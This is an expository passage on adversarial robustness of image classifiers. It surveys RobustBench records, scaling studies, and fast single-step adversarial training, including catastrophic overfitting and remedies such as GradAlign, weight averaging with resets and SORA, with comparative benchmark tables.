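Certified methods save computation by proving only a lower bound on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound, so combining the two can sometimes confine the true value to a narrow range. One MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its designers had trained it specifically to make the proof easy. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the lower bound is usually too low to be useful without such training. However, an evaluator who retrains a network this way may no longer be testing the original defence. In 2018 these methods did not yet work on ImageNet.

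### Current records and the effect of scale

The highest AutoAttack accuracies on RobustBench in July 2026 were 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255, according to Bunzel. Measured the same way, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 44.04%. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and it omits an ImageNet network that Reznik and colleagues list with 62.3%.

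Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies networks after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

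The replacement also sets the gradient to zero for every value it affects. Amini and colleagues mention that this hinders training, but it also hinders gradient attacks. AutoAttack includes Square, which needs no gradients but is usually the weakest of its four attacks on CIFAR-10. Gradient masking could therefore account for part of a gain of two or three points. An attack that ignores the replacement in the backward pass would be a better test.

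The CIFAR-10 network they started from was the product of a study of scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. For good images, the formula recommends increasing weights and images at nearly the same rate, so a hundred times more computation should go into about nine times more weights and eleven times more images.

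By this measure, the previous record network was too large for its training set. With the same training computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, compared with the record network's 70.69%. A larger run on 500 million samples, which took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, reached 73.71%.

The same formula predicts that further scaling will help little. Accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. These predictions extrapolate almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assume today's training methods, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the slow growth within the tested range is better established.

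To check whether the remaining errors came from the network or from the images, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and 39% of those seemed to show an object of another class. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

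Three people from the same team are a very small sample, and they misclassified some of the clean originals too, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a budget of 8/255 always preserves the label. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which leaves a 17-point gap that bad labels can't explain.

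Synthetic training data may also inflate record robustness scores. Pan and Yao warn that this could happen because hundreds of millions of generated images blur the boundary between training and test data. A stronger attack would not correct the scores, because the error would come from the test images and not from the search for perturbations.

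## Random starts and sudden loss of robustness in single-step training

Two methods can train networks to withstand PGD using far less computation than PGD training. "Free" adversarial training needs one forward-backward pass per weight update, and FGSM with a random start needs two. However, a network trained with a single-step method can lose all its robustness within a fraction of an epoch, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

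### "Free" adversarial training

The free training of Shafahi and colleagues uses each backward pass both to strengthen the attack and to update the weights:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images, then run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the images.
2. Move δ by the full budget ε in the direction of the image gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
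3. Update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the batch has gone through m times, then load the next batch and keep δ.

Because of the repeats, an ImageNet run with m = 4 and the computation of 92 ordinary epochs covers the dataset only 23 times.

In free training, the attack is always slightly out of date, because each step uses the gradient for the weights before the latest update. Each new batch also starts with a perturbation computed for different images, and Wong and colleagues saw little reason why it should suit the new ones. They suspected that free training works mainly because its attack starts away from the clean image.

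### FGSM with a random start

To test this idea, they gave FGSM a random starting point:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big\{\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\big)\big\}$$

The attack starts each pixel's perturbation at its own random value within the budget, takes one gradient step of size α, and clips any value that exceeds the budget back to its edge. The earlier random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues used only two starting values per pixel and a shorter gradient step.

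The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
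| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as starting at random, which supports the suspicion about free training. However, a step size of 16/255 removed all the robustness that the random start had provided. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, because the two networks with no robustness classify clean images about as well as the others.

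With the same modern settings, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM version but took almost six times as long. Wong and colleagues describe random-start FGSM as just as effective as PGD training, which is true if it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training.

### Measured training times

Much of the speedup came from techniques unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues borrowed two from DAWNBench, a competition for fast ordinary training. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, reducing the number of epochs needed. The second is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does part of the calculation with 16-bit numbers that recent graphics processors handle faster.

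They then measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on one graphics card.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, with both techniques | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with both techniques | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, with both techniques | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps, original code | 205 | 1,456.2 | 4,965.7 |
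| Free, m = 8, original code | 205 | 197.8 | 674.4 |

PGD training time fell from nearly three and a half days to 17.5 minutes, a 284-fold speed-up, with the same number of attack steps. Part of the speed-up came from using a smaller network. Replacing PGD with random-start FGSM then made training 2.8 times faster.

With the same techniques, free, FGSM and PGD training have times per epoch in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 8.0, very close to their 1, 2 and 8 forward-backward passes. Free training has the shortest epochs but needs so many that it takes as long as PGD in total.

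On ImageNet, random-start FGSM trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four graphics cards, while free training took 52 hours. Robust accuracy was about the same, at 43.4% for FGSM and 43.3% for free training with a budget of 2/255, and 30.2% and 31.1% with 4/255. Free training's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher at the smaller budget and 5.0 points higher at the larger one. Mixed precision alone would reduce free training's time to 39 hours, so the fourfold difference partly reflects better tuning of the FGSM runs.

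### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the table catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero or close to it, while the network remains robust to the single-step attack used in training. Unlike in robust overfitting, this drop also occurs on the training images.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 for 30 epochs, and its robustness collapsed around epoch 23.

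| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

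If the loss is linear throughout the ball, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. When the alignment is 0.05, the gradient at the clean image is almost no help in predicting the gradient a short distance away. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong as PGD for most of the run.

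Pan examined the loss of robustness at a finer scale and found that it took only about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Measurements taken once per epoch would miss this short warning.

A simple safeguard is to run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stop training when accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues used this check with plain FGSM and got a network with 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early. The attack must also be strong enough to reveal the collapse. Pan measured 86% accuracy under three-step PGD on a collapsed network that ten-step PGD broke.

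### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit of a random start to the variety of perturbations it produces. With plain FGSM, the network trains only on the corners of the box of allowed perturbations and may learn to resist only those. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the pixel changes tended to lie further inside the box than they did for a robust network. A random start produces changes of many sizes, so the network also trains on points between the corners.

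To test this explanation, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the variety from PGD training by moving the perturbation to a corner of the box after each ten-step attack and training only on these corners. Robust accuracy averaged 50.64% over five runs, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. Training on corners is therefore enough for robustness if an iterative attack chooses them.

They argue that a random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter. An FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values, which is the longest the budget allows. After a random start, some pixels begin too far from the edge to reach it in one step. The root-mean-square length is then

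$$\sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With a step of α = 1.25ε, 62.5% of the pixels reach the edge of the budget, and the perturbation has length 0.89ε√d. At a budget of 8/255, this is the length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. With α = 2ε, every pixel reaches the edge from any starting point and the length is ε√d again, which fits the collapse at a step of 16/255.

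If length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step should work without a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, using early stopping in every case, got 45.35% robust accuracy from plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, compared with 45.60% from random-start FGSM and 36.35% from plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step. This is stronger evidence than the corner test because it comes from single-step training, where the collapse occurs.

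On CIFAR-10, the kind of random start also seems to matter little. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, compared several starts at a budget of ε = 8/255. A uniform start gave 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A start that moves every pixel by either +ε/2 or −ε/2, followed by a step of ε, gave 42.4%, even though clipping then leaves each pixel changed by only ε/2 or ε.

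The same two-valued start failed on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, Wong and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 26.53% with it over ten runs, and 86.21% with a uniform start and the same step size. The perturbations are almost equally long, about 0.79 and 0.82 of the maximum, so length can't explain the difference. The variety of perturbations seems to matter on MNIST, perhaps because a network can more easily learn to recognise a few fixed changes on nearly black-and-white images.

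Long perturbations don't always cause a collapse, either. N-FGSM, a later method, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.77% with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, compared with 43.09% and 5.33 points for random-start FGSM. Shortening the step works well on CIFAR-10, but neither explanation accounts for all of these results.

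### Random starts at larger budgets

With a random start, single-step training still collapses, but at a somewhat larger perturbation budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255. At 10/255, random-start training ended with 0% robust accuracy.

Early stopping recovers some robustness beyond that limit, but much less than PGD training gives. At 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24%, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM, so the failure is not limited to single-gradient attacks.

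The limit of 9/255 applies to one network trained for 30 epochs. Pan and Yao report a large standard deviation for random-start FGSM in 100-epoch runs at 8/255, even though that budget is below the limit.

On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so the random start was unnecessary at those budgets. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with other random seeds, so the reversal could be due to chance.

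### A collapse caused by a single filter

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that subtracts the neighbouring pixels from the central pixel. This filter and its outgoing weights kept growing until they dominated the network.

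A Laplace filter amplifies noise. For example, one that multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and each of its four neighbours by −1 outputs zero in an evenly grey area, but changing each pixel by 10/255 can shift its output by eight times that amount, or 0.31. The same changes would shift the average of those five pixels by at most 0.04.

Each filter output then goes through a ReLU unit, which passes a gradient back to the image only when it is active. On clean images, most of the Laplace filter's units were inactive, and a little random noise activated nearly half of them. With a single filter and equal outgoing weights, the gradient alignment is the number of units active on both the clean and noisy images divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers active on each. If 10 of 1,000 units are active on the clean image and 500 are active on the noisy one, including the original 10, the alignment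 is 10/√5,000, or 0.14.

Setting the Laplace filter to zero raised the alignment of the whole network from 0.08 to 0.71, about what it had been before the collapse. One filter alone can therefore mislead the single-step attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify the filters responsible for the loss of robustness in deep networks. He and colleagues found one channel in a ResNet that accounted for most of the network's accuracy under FGSM, but removing that channel need not restore robustness. Pan tried to restore it by resetting the most-changed groups of weights to their values before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was spread over much of the network.

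The simple network also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a single-layer network with very many filters and random starting weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and close to 1 for small budgets. Their ResNet-18 also started high, at 0.85, so low alignment develops during training.

### GradAlign

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

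$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) + \lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is uniform random noise within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so the network can't reduce it by making the gradients smaller.

With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. GradAlign also prevented collapse in two-step PGD training at 16/255. Clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training, and robust accuracy came closer to the ten-step result than it did with the other fast methods tested.

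GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, which removes most of the reason for using a single-step attack. Reducing its penalty term requires computing how the image gradients change with the weights, which means backpropagating through a calculation that already includes backpropagation. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 116 for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet it took about ten hours, two hours longer than PGD.

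Later tests also cast doubt on GradAlign's reliability. Zhao and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and all three runs collapsed. The final accuracy was 69.51% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. They do not discuss the conflict with the original result. Differences in the training schedule or penalty strength could explain it, but a method that sensitive to its settings would be hard to use safely.

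### Weight drift and averaged weights

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely shows in the training loss. In a CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM, Pan saved the network every 100 batches. Between the last robust network and the next one saved, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to zero. Once the training attack no longer harms the network, training on the images it produces is much like training on clean ones, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

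The collapse starts before it is visible in the average accuracy. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly lost that robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. Images whose true class scored only slightly above the next-highest class tended to fail earliest.

The running average of the weights, by contrast, kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. After every batch, the program updates the average w̄ from the current weights w:

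$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

This average mostly reflects the last few thousand batches, so a sudden change in w affects it slowly.

Jia and colleagues, however, found that simply averaging the weights did not make random-start FGSM more robust. They attribute this to the non-robust weights included in the average, and propose leaving them out. The two results are compatible, because the average can collapse later than the current weights. Pan examined 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs.

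#### Resetting the weights

Pan proposes replacing the current weights with the averaged weights when a collapse begins. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 images held out from training. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value, the program resets the weights. It waits at least three epochs between resets and makes at most five.

In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every observed collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6 points. The threshold was chosen to lie between these two values. With a threshold of eight points, one run ended at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the threshold to ten delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

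The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average keeps drifting in the same direction as the weights. Pan therefore combined it with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and altered images. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets, but all four runs with resets stayed robust, with an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

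Only one of those four runs needed a reset, so this comparison gives little evidence of how often resetting works. Better evidence comes from a control on that run, in which a reset at a fixed epoch, without any monitoring, also rescued it and gave 49.99%. Four runs without a collapse are too few to show that the method is reliable, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Another collapsed network kept a high PGD accuracy on the held-out images, so this monitoring would have missed the collapse.

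### The backdoor account

Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In their account, one pathway recognises the image and another recognises the perturbation. The trigger is a pattern shared by the perturbations of each class.

To test for such patterns, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and rewarded the network when new perturbations differed from it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, random-start FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD without the reward and 21.00% with it. Discouraging shared patterns therefore prevents the collapse, as the backdoor account predicts.

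Other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. After the collapse, the perturbations of different classes overlapped instead of forming separate clusters. Perturbations within a class were also less similar in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a shared trigger should make them more alike. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of each perturbation.

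They also borrowed remedies from research on backdoors. One epoch of training on clean images brought collapsed networks out of that state, but further single-step training tended to make them collapse again. A more lasting remedy came from the weights themselves, because collapsed networks contained some that were unusually large for their layer. The penalty for these outliers is, apart from a tiny constant that avoids division by zero,

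$$\sum_{l}\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w_l|$$

where w̄ₗ is the mean absolute weight in layer l. The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight that deviates by five times this mean and 148 for one that deviates by fifteen times. Ordinary weights are therefore almost free to change, while outliers become very expensive.

At 16/255, random-start FGSM with this penalty stayed stable in all three runs and reached 22.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 15.7% under AutoAttack. Ordinary squared weight decay did not prevent catastrophic overfitting. The 22.7% is well below the 30.65% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured for PGD training at this budget with a stronger attack. Preventing catastrophic overfitting at large budgets therefore doesn't make single-step training as good as PGD training.

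### Adapting the step size to the loss

*SORA* traces the collapse to the fixed size of the training step. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 had low accuracy under FGSM with a step of 2/255 but high accuracy at 6/255. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists particular step sizes but not those in between.

The proposed method, also called SORA, estimates how far the loss keeps rising along the attack direction. Let g be the image gradient where the attack computes it, p its signs, and g′ the image gradient at the altered image. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and p·g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, as it does for a quadratic loss, the best step is inversely proportional to 1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁. SORA uses

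$$\alpha^* = \min\!\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}\Big)$$

and takes the maximum, 2ε, when the slope has not fallen at all. If the slope has halved, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If it has fallen to zero, the step is about 5/255.

This takes almost no extra computation because the backward pass for the weight update can also produce g′, as in free training. The estimate is ready too late for the current batch, so the program applies a running average of it to the next batch. The program also draws a separate step between zero and α* for each pixel. It limits the result only to valid pixel values, so training perturbations can exceed the budget.

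A drop in the cosine between g and g′ can also be an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure provided the same early sign, but computing it requires an extra gradient.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for nearly the whole run. The adaptation mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where SORA adjusted the step throughout training. Its accuracy there under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and plain FGSM 0.00%. SORA used the same settings on every dataset. *SORA* reports that a search found no settings that made the earlier methods work well on both PathMNIST and the usual datasets.

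The paper stresses both variety and step size, but its test on PathMNIST suggests that step size matters much more. Removing the random choice of a step for each pixel lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%.

### Comparison with multi-step training

Comparisons between fast methods are often unfair because their networks, schedules and training data differ. Pan and Yao avoided this by training every method for 100 epochs with the same settings and keeping the network that did best under PGD on held-out images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The last fast method in the table is Pan's later one, trained under the same protocol with three or four runs per dataset. NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and altered images, and LIET removes information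 about the label from the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
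| Score penalties with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

On CIFAR-10, the best fast methods roughly match PGD training with weight averaging, in about half the time or less. Several fast methods beat plain PGD training by more than five points, but Pan and Yao say they used weight averaging with every method, so PGD training with weight averaging is the fairer comparison.

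Results on CIFAR-10 don't reliably predict which fast method will work on other datasets. NuAT came close to the top on CIFAR-10 but was the worst method in the table on both harder datasets. The method with resets led on those two, but almost none of its runs there needed a reset, so its lead came from its training loss. Pan had also tuned the penalty strengths for each dataset by comparing AutoAttack results, which may explain part of the method's 0.25-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-100.
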